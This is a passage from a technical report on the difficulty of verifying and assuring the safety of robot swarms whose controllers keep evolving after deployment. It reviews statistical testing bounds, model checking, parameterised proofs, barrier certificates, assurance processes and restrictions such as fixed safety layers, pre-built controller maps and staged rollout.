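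Two of the collectors performed equally well alone, but when paired with the same dropper, one formed the best specialist team and the other the worst. The collector on the best team covered the whole area at the bottom of the slope, while the other circled on one side and could miss objects that landed elsewhere. Pairs of generalists beat all the specialist teams, partly because a specialist team fails if either member does. The study was small, with three evolutionary runs per role and ten trials per team, but it shows that solo test scores may not rank teams correctly.

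The number of possible mixtures also grows quickly with the number of types. Twenty robots can form 21 mixtures if there are two types and 10,626 if there are five, counting mixtures that leave out some types. In a swarm that keeps evolving, both the types and their shares change during the mission.

### When the number of active robots changes

Evolution can affect how many robots are working as well as what they do. *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution via Spatial Mating* (Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar, 2026) reports on a simulation in which robots could die and pairs could produce new ones. It started with 30 four-legged robots in a 25-by-25-metre area. The robots evolved to walk far, and distance determined their fitness.

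When a rule held the population at 30 by removing the least fit robots, how the robots found partners made little difference. The best fitness was 1.772 when they paired with the nearest robot and 1.689 when they paired at random. With ten runs each, this 4.9% gap may be noise.

The population became unstable when survival depended on energy. Robots lost energy in every generation and each time they mated. They could mate only inside small zones, which moved after each mating. When there were few zones, the robots mated too rarely to replace those that died, and when there were many, the population grew until it reached 100 and the simulation stopped.

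| Mating zones | Runs that died out | Runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 94% | 6% |
| 13 | 81% | 19% |
| 15 | 45% | 55% |
| 17 | 15% | 85% |

Peterson and colleagues put the tipping point at about 14.7 zones. Near it, populations headed for one extreme or the other. Their final size averaged about 50, but an operator should not have expected a population to settle near that size.

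The researchers then made robots more likely to die in crowded places, raising the base risk of 1% per generation by up to 10 percentage points. Between 42 and 45 of every 45 runs now lasted the full 100 generations. But the robots became worse at walking, because good walkers reached the mating zones and died in the crowds there, while poor walkers survived by staying alone.

A real swarm cannot produce new robots, so its population cannot explode in this way, but it can shrink, as swarms running mEDEA did. The effect of the crowding rule may also occur in real swarms. An operator who switched off robots in crowded places to prevent collisions would be selecting against whatever had brought them there, which might be skill at the task.

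### Tracing where controllers came from

An operator who sees a swarm's behaviour change will want to know whether it is adapting or drifting. One tool is a family tree that links every genome that has controlled a robot to the genome it came from. In the 2022 experiments, Boumaza used such trees to calculate, among other things:

- **Founder survival:** the share of the original genomes that still have descendants.
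- **Takeover time:** the generation from which all active genomes descend from one founder.
- **Most recent common ancestor:** the latest genome from which all the current ones descend. If it is recent, the robots' controllers are closely related.

When robots chose genomes by score, one founder's descendants took over, whereas choosing by difference left two to five founders with descendants after 500 generations. A method that combined score and difference also preserved several lineages, but its robots did not specialise. An operator can therefore use a family tree to see that the swarm is running out of alternatives, but not to tell how many behaviours it has.

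In a simulator, one program can record every new genome. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (2024) explains that such central records become less practical when evolution runs on many separate processors, and a scattered swarm has the same problem. An alternative called hereditary stratigraphy stores the history in the genomes themselves. *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* (2024) describes the method:

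1. Each genome carries a list of random numbers, called fingerprints, that does not affect behaviour.
2. A new genome inherits its parent's list and adds one fingerprint.
3. Someone later compares the lists. If two lists match up to generation 40 and differ from generation 41, the lineages probably split there.

If a fingerprint is a number from 0 to 255, two unrelated lineages have about a 1 in 256 chance of matching at any one generation, so a long run of matches is strong evidence of shared ancestry. Dropping some fingerprints from a genome saves memory but makes the dates less exact. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (2025) presents an efficient way to rebuild trees from these incomplete lists.

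The developers designed this method for very large computer simulations, not for robots. A swarm that mixes genomes from two parents would need more than a simple tree, though the *Guide to Tracking Phylogenies* mentions that individual genes can carry fingerprints too. As *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (2024) describes, the reconstruction compares the genomes that exist at the end, so a controller that caused an accident and then died out without descendants would leave no trace unless its robot had kept a log.

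Bredeche and colleagues recommend using methods from population genetics to separate selection from drift. The idea is to compare a type's growth with what random copying would produce. If 40 of 200 robots run a certain type of controller and 60 run it a generation later, selection is a better explanation than chance, because random copying would produce a rise that large less than once in 1,000 times. In a swarm of 20, random copying would produce the same proportional rise, from 4 robots to at least 6, about 20% of the time. Chance swings are even larger when some robots meet more robots than others do, so the operator of a small swarm may have to watch for many generations before knowing whether a new behaviour is spreading because it works.

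## Why a test before deployment stops holding

A test before deployment can examine the controller the robots start with, the learning process that will produce later controllers, or a limit that no controller may cross, and each of these needs different evidence. In a warehouse, for example, engineers might want to show that the robots deliver 40 boxes an hour on the first morning, that they still deliver 40 after evolving for a week, and that none ever drives faster than half a metre per second.

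| What engineers verify | Evidence they need | When the evidence stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| The starting controller | Trials of that controller, or a proof about it | When robots begin to replace it |
| The learning process | Many complete runs, each as long as the mission | When the site differs from those in the runs |
| A limit on every controller | A proof covering every controller the robots could produce, or a mechanism that enforces the limit whatever the controller does | When an assumption of the proof is false or the mechanism breaks |

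### What clean trials prove

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of its trials. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n        (because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3)
```

After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. At 30 seconds per trial, one robot would take 25 hours to run them.

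An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate is a modest result even for a swarm that never learns. Fifty robots complete 6,000 30-second periods every hour, so a failure rate of 0.1% would mean six failures an hour. But if the controller is frozen, the mission itself adds evidence. After one hour without a failure, there are 9,000 clean trials instead of 3,000, and the bound falls to 0.033%, provided the periods are independent and conditions stay the same.

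Now suppose that each of the fifty robots loads a new controller every 30 seconds. The swarm then tries 6,000 controllers an hour, none of which were tested in the 3,000 trials. Testing an hour's worth of controllers to the same standard would take 150,000 robot-hours. In practice, each controller's only trial is its use in the field. By the same formula, one trial without a failure shows only that a controller's failure rate is probably below 95%.

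The parent's record is some evidence about a new controller. To quantify that evidence, engineers would need to know how often a small mutation causes a large change in behaviour, which the starting controller's trials don't measure.

### Counting the mixtures

Leopardi and colleagues' collectors showed that solo tests may not predict how robots perform together, so engineers would also have to test mixtures of controllers. The number of possible mixtures is:

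```
mixtures of k controllers among N robots = (N + k − 1)! / (N! × (k − 1)!)
```

Ten robots and four controllers give 286 mixtures, including those that leave some controllers out. At 25 hours of trials per mixture, testing them all would take the swarm almost ten months. If a mutation then produces a fifth controller, the total rises to 1,001, which adds 715 untested mixtures. Both totals are for interchangeable robots. If it matters which robot runs which controller, for example because one robot has a worn wheel, four controllers can be assigned in 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million.

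Most of these mixtures probably behave much like similar ones, so sensible engineers would test only a sample. But it is hard to know which to include, because a single odd robot may matter more than expected. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes research in which a robot's partial failure caused more problems than its total failure. A robot with a bad controller is more like a partially failed one, because it keeps moving and interacting with the others.

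### Checking every path

Trials can only sample what a swarm might do, whereas model checking examines every possible behavior of a simplified model of the swarm. Engineers describe the system as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them, and write the requirement as a logical formula. A program then either confirms that every possible sequence of states meets the requirement or returns a sequence that breaks it.

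Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied this to the alpha algorithm, a simple set of rules for keeping a swarm together by radio:

1. Drive forward and keep checking how many other robots are in range.
2. If the number falls below a threshold, called alpha, turn round and drive back.
3. When enough robots are in range again, turn in a random direction and carry on.

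The requirement was that no robot should lose the others permanently. To make the model finite, the researchers put the robots on a small grid where a robot leaving on one side reappeared on the opposite side. On a 5-by-5 grid, a robot has 25 positions, 4 directions and 2 modes (driving normally or trying to rejoin), which makes 200 states. Two robots have 200² = 40,000 joint states, and three have 8 million.

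The requirement held on every grid tested with two robots moving at the same time and a threshold of one neighbour, but it failed with three robots. In one failing sequence, two robots drive north together while the third drives south. The third loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. The two in front still have each other in range, so neither turns back.

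Extending the radio range or raising the threshold to two didn't solve the problem. Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failures in a separate simulation and traced them to a known flaw in the algorithm, which a later version was designed to fix. They also point out that ordinary simulations of this algorithm, typically with 40 robots, cover only a tiny share of the possible paths.

A model-checking result, however, is only as reliable as the model. In a model where the robots moved one at a time, even two of them could lose each other permanently. Dixon and colleagues concluded that simultaneous movement was more realistic, because the real robots check their contacts several times per step and so react almost together. That judgement applied to a particular program on particular robots, and someone would have to make it again if the program changed.

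The number of states also grows very quickly. Three robots on an 8-by-8 grid have 134 million, and some of the three-robot checks took hours. Evolution would make this far worse, because the model would also have to record which controller each robot is running. The robots in Watson and colleagues' lamp experiment had 65,536 possible controllers. Including these would raise the number of joint states for three robots on the 5-by-5 grid from 8 million to about 2 × 10²¹, even without the robots' energy levels.

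### Proofs for any number of robots

A result for three robots may not hold for thirty. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) developed a method that can sometimes determine whether a result holds for every swarm size. The method is a form of parameterised verification, which treats the number of robots as a parameter instead of fixing it.

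The method starts from a template that describes one robot, and all the others are copies of that robot. The program follows one robot (or a few) in detail. For the rest, it records only which states contain at least one robot, not how many. This summary is finite however large the swarm is. If the requirement holds in the summary, it holds for every swarm size. If it fails there, it may still hold for real swarms, because the summary also allows some sequences that no real swarm could produce.

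In that case the program looks for a cutoff, a swarm size beyond which adding robots never changes whether the swarm meets the requirement. For the alpha algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid, without collision avoidance, the cutoff was three. The requirement failed with three robots, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio concluded that it fails for every larger swarm. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took 15 seconds. Checking a seven-robot swarm directly ran out of time. The method doesn't always work, since some swarms have no cutoff and the search may never end.

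Kouvaros and Lomuscio's main assumption is that the robots are "behaviourally identical". Their proof needs this to apply a result about one robot to all the others, and to ensure that an extra robot only adds another copy of behaviour already in the model. Once a robot loads a mutated controller, neither step is valid. A result about robot 1 no longer applies to robot 2, and a fourth robot might do something that none of the first three could, so a cutoff of three no longer holds.

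This restriction was common. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) notes it in two other approaches to verifying swarms. Researchers have since loosened it. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) allows several roles, each with its own template. *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio) builds chosen faults into the template to cover robots that misbehave. *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano) calculates the largest share of faulty robots for which a requirement still holds. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extends the approach to robots that perceive through a neural network, though a conventional program still chooses their actions and they all still share one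 template. In each case the designers have to write down the roles, faults or networks before the verification starts.

In principle, a template could also describe evolution by letting a robot switch at any moment to any controller on a finite list. The robots would then be identical again, in the sense that each could run any controller on the list. For Ben Zion and colleagues' Kilobots, which only copied one another's weights, the list would have at most 64 entries.

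But such a proof has to hold for every order in which robots might load the controllers, including very unlikely ones. The lamp robots' list would include the controller with all its weights at zero, which never moves the robot. It would be impossible to prove that the robots keep reaching the lamp, because they might all load that controller and keep it. A speed limit could still be proved if every controller on the list obeyed it. This kind of proof is much better suited to limits on what robots may do than to guarantees of how well they will work.

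### Testing the learning process instead

Engineers could test the evolutionary process itself by running it many times and measuring how often it leads to an acceptable swarm.

For example, in a simulation by Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues in which moving suddenly began to use energy, the swarm died out in 3 of 100 runs. From this we can say with 95% confidence that the true extinction rate is below about 7.6%. Calculating this bound doesn't require inspecting any controllers, and the bound reflects the effects of mixtures of controllers because every run includes whatever mixtures evolved.

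Each complete run therefore counts as only one trial. The runs also have to last as long as the mission, because a swarm that works well after an hour may have drifted or lost a useful behaviour by the eighth. For an eight-hour mission, showing that at most 1% of runs fail takes about 300 runs without a failure, or 100 days of continuous operation. Showing that at most 0.1% fail takes 3,000 runs, or 2.7 years. Hardware experiments have used far fewer runs. Jones and colleagues did 20, which is a lot for the field, but even 20 perfect runs would only have shown that the failure rate was below 14%.

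Simulation makes the runs much cheaper, but it brings back the reality gap.

More fundamentally, the figures apply only to sites like those in the test runs, but a main reason for letting a swarm evolve is to use it at sites nobody could model beforehand. Suppose 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate of at most 0.1% at familiar kinds of site, but 5% of missions go to sites unlike any of them. The tests don't cover those missions, all of which could fail, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 5.1%. More tests at familiar sites would hardly change this number. The 5% is also a guess, because nobody can count unforeseen kinds of site.

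The objection is weaker in some cases than in others. Bredeche and colleagues say designers may be unable to model a situation because they don't know the environment or what users will want, or because the robots' interactions are too complicated to predict. Engineers can still test a swarm with complicated interactions by running it repeatedly and observing outcomes they could not have calculated. If a company wants its swarm to evolve in warehouses that differ only in layout, it can sample layouts and get a meaningful failure rate. Testing is much harder for a swarm sent into a collapsed building.

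### Frozen controllers lose their guarantees too

Defenders of learning swarms rightly point out that a frozen controller's test results also depend on the site, so they may be worthless if the site changes, even though the software stays the same.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, show how this happens to a mathematical proof of safety. The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state of the system a number. It must satisfy three conditions:

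```
B(state) ≤ 0                   for every starting state
B(state) > 0                   for every unsafe state
B(next state) ≤ λ × B(state)   for every safe state, where λ is between 0 and 1
```

Suppose a machine starts at −4 and λ is 0.5. Its next value is at most −2, the one after that at most −1, and so on. The value can never rise above zero, so the machine can never reach an unsafe state.

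If somebody then leaves a pallet in the machine's path, positions that used to be safe become unsafe. Some of them may have values below zero, which breaks the second condition. The certificate doesn't prove that the machine will avoid the pallet, and a controller trained without the pallet may drive into it.

Lv and colleagues repair the proof only where the change occurred. Their program draws a box around the new obstacle and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it first tries to fix the certificate alone. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and as a last resort it retrains the controller for that region. It then checks that the machine can cross the edge of the box safely in both directions.

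The repair method worked in every case on four benchmark tasks with five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the repair method was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired system received 16.2% less reward than the original.

The counter-reply is correct that a frozen controller loses its guarantee when something outside it changes. An evolving swarm, however, can lose a tested behaviour without any outside change, as the 19 e-pucks did when they stopped gathering at the "sun". With a frozen controller, engineers also know which software is running, so they can look for the cause outside it and repeat the old tests with the pallet in place. The new results will hold until the next change. If the controllers have changed too, the old tests are no longer a baseline.

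Lv and colleagues' system sometimes changes the controller after deployment, as embodied evolution does. The main difference is whether the new controller is checked before it runs. Their system has to verify the new combination before it can guarantee safety again, whereas in embodied evolution a new controller is normally first tested when it is first used.

This method would be hard to use in a swarm, though. The repair needs equations for how the machine moves and a clear description of the new obstacle. In a swarm, the other robots are also moving obstacles, and every 30 seconds evolution may change how they move.

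A swarm with a frozen controller is easier to predict, but it cannot adapt, so a swarm that keeps evolving might do the job better after a change. An operator may have to choose between them, and the right choice depends on how much harm a bad controller can do.

### What assurance guidance for swarms covers

Companies that need to convince a customer or regulator that a system is safe usually follow an assurance process, a set of steps that produces evidence and an argument linking it to the safety claims. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, wrote one specifically for swarms, because existing robot safety standards dealt with individual robots and not with behaviour that arises from their interactions. (The tests near the fire exit described in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* were based on its specifications.) It has six stages:

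1. Define what the safety case has to cover.
2. Write the safety requirements for the swarm.
3. Decide what data and test environments are needed.
4. Design the robots' behaviour.
5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Install it on the robots and test it again in realistic conditions.

Its main example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events. The sample requirements show how differently a change of controller can affect the evidence:

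| Sample requirement | If the controllers keep changing |
|---|---|
| Each robot weighs less than 3 kg | Nothing changes, because no controller can alter a robot's weight |
| Robots drive slower than 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a guest | The evidence holds only if something outside the learned controller enforces the limit |
| Fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery area at any time | Engineers need new evidence, because this depends on what the robots do together |

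Another requirement is fewer than one high-impact collision in a day of faultless operation. By the 3/n rule, showing that at least 99% of days meet this requirement would take about 300 test days, all of them meeting it, even if the software never changed.

This process allows evolved behaviour as long as the evolution finishes by the end of stage 4. Developers verify the finished algorithm and then install it. They can return to an earlier stage when they find a problem, but no stage covers software that changes itself after installation. If the process were applied literally to the fifty robots above, developers would have to return to stage 5 about 6,000 times an hour.

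Abeywickrama and colleagues left the adaptation of individual robots through machine learning outside the scope of AERoS. They suggested that others could add it by applying AMLAS, the machine learning guidance on which they based AERoS, but they describe AMLAS as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples before it is deployed. Applying AMLAS would help with a robot whose camera software had learned to recognise guests beforehand, but not with one that goes on evolving among them. They also mention the need for assurance that continues while a system runs, but AERoS doesn't provide it.

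### Proofs that cover later updates

Recent research on systems that keep learning has not closed this gap. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* lists insufficient guarantees of convergence, stability and safety among the main obstacles to robots that redesign their own models. *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) compares current methods of checking learned updates by when the check happens. Several compare an old network with its replacement offline, and can bound the difference or show statistically that the new one is no worse. For a group of methods that adapt a network while it is in use, the paper lists no guarantee for any individual decision.

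A more promising approach is to prove, before further learning begins, that a whole range of controllers is safe. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for a single simulated agent. It starts with a network that is safe on its original task and a list of the unsafe moves in each situation. It then calculates how far each weight can move, up or down, before the network might choose an unsafe move. These limits form a box of permitted weight values, and the proof covers every network inside it. If a later update would take the weights outside the box, the method moves them back to its edge.

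The proof needs a test that covers many networks at once. The agent always makes the move to which its network gives the highest probability, so the test uses the total probability of the safe moves. Suppose two of four moves are safe and their probabilities add up to more than 2/3. At least one of them must then be above 1/3, and each unsafe move must be below 1/3, so the agent will choose a safe one. With m safe moves, the threshold is m / (m + 1). If the lowest possible total for the networks in the box is above the threshold, every one of them is safe in that situation.

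The researchers tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. It first learned one map and then a second with the holes in different places. They then put it back on the first map:

| Method of learning the second map | Safe choices in risky squares, first map | Runs without a fall, first map |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% |
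| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| Weights kept inside the box | 100% | 100% |

All three methods mastered the second map. The penalty was elastic weight consolidation, which inspired Leuzzi and colleagues' attempt to stop a swarm from forgetting. The penalty helped, but a penalty only discourages dangerous changes, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

The first row also shows how a test can mislead. Without restrictions, the agent still made a safe choice in 88% of the risky squares, but it fell in nine runs out of ten because the few squares where it chose badly were on its usual route. An engineer who sampled squares at random would have badly underestimated the danger.

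The guarantee covers the holes on the first map but not those on the second, so it can preserve old safety knowledge but not add to it. The box may also contain no network that can do the new job. And the guarantee works only when the situations are finite and somebody can say which moves are unsafe in each of them.

Anisimov and colleagues did not test it on robots or on groups. In a swarm, whether a move is safe often depends on what the neighbours do next, so the list of unsafe moves would have to remain correct for neighbours running any controller in the box. Keeping the box small makes this easier but leaves the robots less to learn.

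## Limits on what robots may learn and pass on

SafeAdapt makes later learning easier to verify by keeping each of a network's weights within a set range. Designers of evolving swarms can also use cruder restrictions, such as excluding some behaviour from evolution, letting robots choose only from finished controllers, testing new controllers before use, or controlling which genomes robots accept. Each restriction rules out some behaviour that the swarm might have needed.

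### Fixed safety layers

The simplest restriction is a hand-written rule that can overrule the evolved controller, like the obstacle avoidance in Jones and colleagues' frisbee experiment. They added the rule mainly because their simulator modelled collisions badly, but the same design works as a safety measure. The rule is not part of the genome, so mutation cannot remove it. Watson and colleagues also kept their lamp robots' reset routine outside the genome, so evolution could not change it.

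The evolved part still affects how well the rule protects a robot. The robots' proximity sensors had a range of 3 cm, and the controller updated ten times a second. A robot driving at a wall at its top speed of 13 cm per second covers 3 cm in 0.23 seconds, which leaves time for two updates. If two robots drive at each other at that speed, there is time for only one. The fixed layer should therefore also include a speed limit. The sensors sat about 35 mm above the floor, so they detected walls and other robots but not the 20 mm high frisbee. This suited the task, but the robots would also have failed to detect a cable on the floor.

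Evolved behaviour can also come to depend on the fixed layer. When two of these robots pushed the frisbee together, the avoidance rule helped by keeping them apart, so an engineer who later improved the rule would have to test the pushing again. Kaiser and Hamann's stationary swarms relied on a safety rule in much the same way.

A ban on contact would also rule out swarms like Ben Zion and colleagues' Kilobots, which had to push past one another.

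Designers can go further and fix almost everything. O'Dowd, Studley and Winfield (2014), in *The Distributed Co-Evolution of an On-Board Simulator and Controller*, had ten real e-pucks collect virtual food items and take them to a nest. Obstacle avoidance always took priority. Evolution could change only whether a robot searched at random, drove towards a light or drove away from it, with one setting for when it carried food and another for when it did not. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 possible controllers, few enough to test them all beforehand. However, ten robots can form 43,758 different mixtures of nine controllers. The robots also could never evolve to find the nest by following the wall.

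### Ranges for the values that evolve

Designers can also give each value in the genome a permitted range and test the robots at both ends of that range. An outright limit is more reliable than Leuzzi and colleagues' penalty on genetic distance.

Testing only the ends of a range is enough when the worst case lies at one of them. For example, a robot that slows down by 1 metre per second every second needs 12.5 cm to stop from its top speed of 0.5 metres per second, and less from any lower speed. One braking test at the top speed therefore covers the whole range.

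Other values are most dangerous in the middle. Suppose a genome sets the probability that a robot passes oncoming robots on its own left. Two robots get in each other's way if one goes left and the other goes right. If their probabilities are p and q, then:

```
chance of conflict = p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p)
```

Robots never conflict if they all have a probability of 0 or all have a probability of 1. If they all have a probability of 0.5, half of their meetings end in conflict, and a robot with a probability of 0 always conflicts with one that has a probability of 1. An engineer who tested only the swarms in which every robot had 0 or every robot had 1 would wrongly conclude that the whole range was safe.

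In this example, testing every combination of extremes across the robots would have exposed the problem. But ten robots with four values each have 2⁴⁰ such combinations, or about a trillion. Even testing all of them would not be enough for most neural networks, because their worst behaviour may not occur at extreme weights.

A permitted range can also stop a swarm from adapting to damage. If each wheel's speed must stay between 60% and 100%, a robot whose left wheel can reach only 50% cannot drive straight, because it is not allowed to slow its right wheel to match.

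### Choosing from controllers made beforehand

A swarm can adapt during a mission without creating new controllers if its designers supply a large and varied collection of them beforehand. The robots or an operator then only have to find one that suits the new conditions. *OTA Updates for Robotic Swarms*, a page by the robotics laboratory MIST Lab about "over-the-air" (wireless) software updates, describes a simple version of this approach that others had flown with 50 fixed-wing drones. The drones carried a set of finished behaviours, and an operator chose between them during the flight.

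Bossens and Tarapore (2020), in *QED*, developed a way to build a much larger collection. QED stands for Quality-Environment-Diversity. It produces an environment-performance map, a table with one cell for each kind of environment and at most one controller in each cell. Six attributes define an environment: the robots' top speed, the number of robots, the size of the arena, the number of obstacles and the ranges of two types of sensor. Each attribute has four possible values, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 cells. A computer fills the map in simulation:

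1. It creates 2,000 random controllers and tests each in a randomly chosen environment.
2. It stores a controller in the cell for that environment if the cell is empty or the controller beats the one already there.
3. It picks a stored controller at random, mutates a copy and tests the copy in another random environment, storing it by the same rule.
4. It repeats step 3 about 2.4 million times.

One such map took about 900 hours to compute on a 40-core processor. The map is complete before the mission, unlike the grids in Hart and colleagues' algorithm, which robots fill as they work.

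Bossens and Tarapore tested the maps on ten simulated Thymio robots with five tasks, such as gathering, spreading out and patrolling. They gave each robot one of eight conditions at random, including faulty front sensors, a wheel at half speed and no fault. Across 250 combinations of faults, swarms using QED lost a median of 23% of their performance if they kept their old controller and 8% if they switched to the best one in the map. With three other ways of organising the map, switching reduced median losses from up to 25% to 12% or less. Some swarms with faulty front sensors recovered by driving backwards and relying on their rear sensors.

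These results don't include the time needed to find the best controller. Testing all 4,096 controllers on one real swarm, with ten trials of 400 seconds each, would take 190 days. The variety also lowered performance under normal conditions. In the spreading-out task, the best controller in a QED map reached 81–87% of the highest performance observed, compared with 93–100% for the other maps.

Every robot in the swarm also had to run the same controller. This is a serious limitation when one robot has a slow left wheel and another a slow right wheel, because they need opposite corrections. In flocking, where robots must move together in the same direction, the recovered swarms reached only 17–24% of the best performance observed.

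### Searching the map in an hour

Bossens and Tarapore (2020), in *Rapidly adapting robot swarms with Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimisation*, made the search much faster. They used a map of about 500 controllers, organised by how the swarm behaved rather than by environment. The scores from the original simulation serve as first predictions of how well each controller will work after a fault. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then chooses what to test:

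```
next controller = the untested one with the highest value of
                  (predicted score + α × uncertainty)
```

The number α sets how strongly the search favours controllers with uncertain predictions. With α = 1, it would choose a controller with a prediction of 4.5 and an uncertainty of 1.5 over one with a prediction of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5. After each test, the search also corrects its predictions for similar controllers. If a controller that relies on the front sensors does badly, others that behave like it move down the list.

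The researchers tried this on six simulated Thymio robots that had to collect food. The search could test up to 30 controllers in an hour, and it improved performance by as much as 80% over the level just after the fault. The table compares the search with picking controllers from the map at random, with scores in food items per robot.

| Disturbance | Bayesian search | Random picks |
|---|---|---|
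| Faulty proximity sensors | 3.01 | 2.48 |
| Faulty floor sensors | 1.93 | 1.74 |
| Slow wheels | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| One robot out of control at the nest | 2.79 | 2.39 |
| One robot stuck on a food source | 2.85 | 2.45 |
| Only one food source left | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The differences for slow wheels and for the single food source were not statistically significant. Random picks reached 82–90% of the Bayesian scores, so much of the benefit may come from having a varied map at all. Recovery was also far from complete. With no faults, the best controller in the map collected just over 5 items per robot, about three times as many as the swarm with slow wheels collected after an hour of searching.

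### What testing the map leaves out

A finished map of controllers solves a large part of the testing problem, because engineers can examine every controller before deployment and mutation cannot add new ones. If all the robots run the same controller, as in the main version of the Bayesian search, testing each controller on a whole swarm also covers the robots' interactions.

The guarantee becomes much weaker when robots choose separately. Bossens and Tarapore also tested a decentralised version in which each robot tried its own controllers and shared results with robots that had the same fault. This sped up the search, but performance fell when the researchers combined each robot's best controller into one swarm. They point out that a robot's own score does not measure its effect on the others. Six robots choosing from 500 controllers can form about 22 trillion mixtures, so engineers could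 test only a tiny share.

Switching between controllers needs its own tests, even when the whole swarm switches together. Suppose one controller makes robots pass on the left and another on the right. Each is safe when every robot runs it, but robots may collide while some have switched and others have not. With 500 controllers, there are 249,500 possible switches from one to another.

Wireless software updates raise the same problem, and MIST Lab solves it with a barrier. Each robot first enters a safe state, such as hovering or landing, and adds an entry to a shared table. When the number of entries equals the number of robots, they all switch to the new version. The laboratory used its tools in field experiments with several drone models and a wheeled robot. A barrier prevents mixed versions, but one robot that never adds its entry can hold up all the others. If the swarm stops counting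 that robot, the robot may return later with the old version.

### Screening a controller before it takes over

A swarm that creates new controllers can test each one in simulation before loading it. The robots of Jones and colleagues ran these simulations on board. To avoid relying on weak evidence when choosing parents, they halved the score of any tree that had run only once. For the other trees, they used a cautious estimate that allowed for noise.

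*Towards Accelerated Distributed Evolution for Adaptive Behaviours in Swarm Robotics*, by O'Dowd, Winfield and Studley, describes an earlier system in which groups of two to eight real e-pucks evolved obstacle avoidance in on-board simulators. Each simulator ran each candidate controller on four simulated robots, stopped the trial if any of them collided and used the lowest of the four scores. This was sensible, since an average could hide one bad crash. But all four simulated robots ran the same controller, whereas a real robot's neighbours might be running others.

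Suppose 10% of new controllers are dangerous, and screening in the simulator rejects 90% of those but also 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 10 dangerous and 720 safe ones would pass, so about 1.4% of the controllers that reach the motors would be dangerous. For fifty robots that each load a new controller every 30 seconds, screening would reduce the number of dangerous controllers from 600 an hour to about 82, but the swarm would lose a fifth of its safe new controllers.

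Running the simulation again would catch some of the remaining dangerous controllers if they had passed by luck, but not if they had passed because the simulator leaves out the hazard. For example, a controller that would drive a robot off stairs can pass every time in a simulator that has no stairs.

O’Dowd and colleagues tried to correct the simulator during the mission by letting it evolve too. In their 2014 food-collecting experiment, each robot's simulator had one gene, which selected one of three simulated worlds: a light over the nest, a light on the opposite side of the arena or no light. The robots worked as follows:

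1. Each robot tested ten controllers in its simulated world, which took about 34 seconds, and loaded the best one once its current controller had worked for a minute.
2. It measured how well the loaded controller collected food in the real arena.
3. It sent that score and its simulator's gene to any robot within 25 cm.
4. It adopted the gene with the highest real score among those it had received and its own, then mutated it.

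The idea is that a robot with an accurate simulator should evolve better controllers, so accurate simulators should spread without anyone measuring the real world. This partly worked. With a light over the nest, the robots learned to drive towards it when carrying food, and collected about twice as much food as in the other situations. With no light, the average value of the simulators' gene corresponded to the correct world. But that world occupied the middle third of the gene's range, where the average of random genes would also fall. O'Dowd and colleagues argue that random genes would have varied more.

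With the light opposite the nest, the simulators wrongly settled on a world without a light. Driving away from the light helped the real robots only a little, so their scores gave little evidence of which simulator was right. In another set of runs, the researchers moved the light from the nest to the opposite side after 25 minutes. Food collection dropped sharply, and the simulators had still not settled on the new position when the runs ended 25 minutes later. The screening was therefore least reliable just after a change, when the robots most needed new controllers.

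### Trying a controller on a few robots first

Software companies often send an update to a few users before everyone else. A swarm could similarly run a new controller on one robot, then on five, and let the rest copy it only if nothing goes wrong. MIST Lab adopted incremental deployment from wireless sensor networks for its own updates. For evolving swarms, the support for this approach comes more from calculations than from experiments.

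If a new controller fails dangerously in 5% of its trials, 60 trials have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. At 30 seconds each, they take half an hour on one robot or six minutes on five. The other robots keep their old controllers during the test, so most of the swarm is safe from the new one. But the swarm adapts much more slowly. A robot that now tries 960 controllers in an eight-hour mission could fully test only 16.

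Staged copying also requires changing the usual evolutionary loop. A robot benefits from the trials on other robots only if it loads an exact copy of the tested genome, without mutating it first. Designers could reserve mutation for a few test robots and have the others only copy, as the Kilobots did.

Trials on a few robots cannot reveal problems that appear only in larger swarms. One robot parked near an exit does little harm, but twenty may block it.

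### Protecting the exchange of genomes

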